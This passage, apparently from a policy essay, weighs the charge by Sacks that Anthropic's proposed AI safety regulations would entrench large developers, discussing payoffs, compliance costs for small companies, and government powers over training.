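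The objection has some force. In the payoff table, a law that makes both developers wait raises their combined profits by 400 million, but the table doesn't measure whether customers are better off. An agreement between two companies to release products more slowly would normally look like a cartel. Licensed testers, embedded evaluators and risk assessments also cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so they can keep newcomers out. Anthropic's February policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but a legislature would have to write that protection into the law.

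The proposals also include measures that a company seeking protection from competitors would not need. A government that can block training could block Anthropic's as easily as a newcomer's, and evaluators inside the company would see information it now keeps private. Whether the public gains depends on how likely a serious accident is without the rules, and on whether officials or the companies decide what counts as safe. Sacks's charge gives a legislature good reason to write the details itself instead of adopting a developer's draft.

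But the charge also conflicts with the claim that strict rules would drive developers away. If the largest developers want strict rules because they would profit from them, they won't leave over those rules. A legislator who accepts Sacks's argument should worry that smaller companies will leave the market and that the largest ones will face too little competition.
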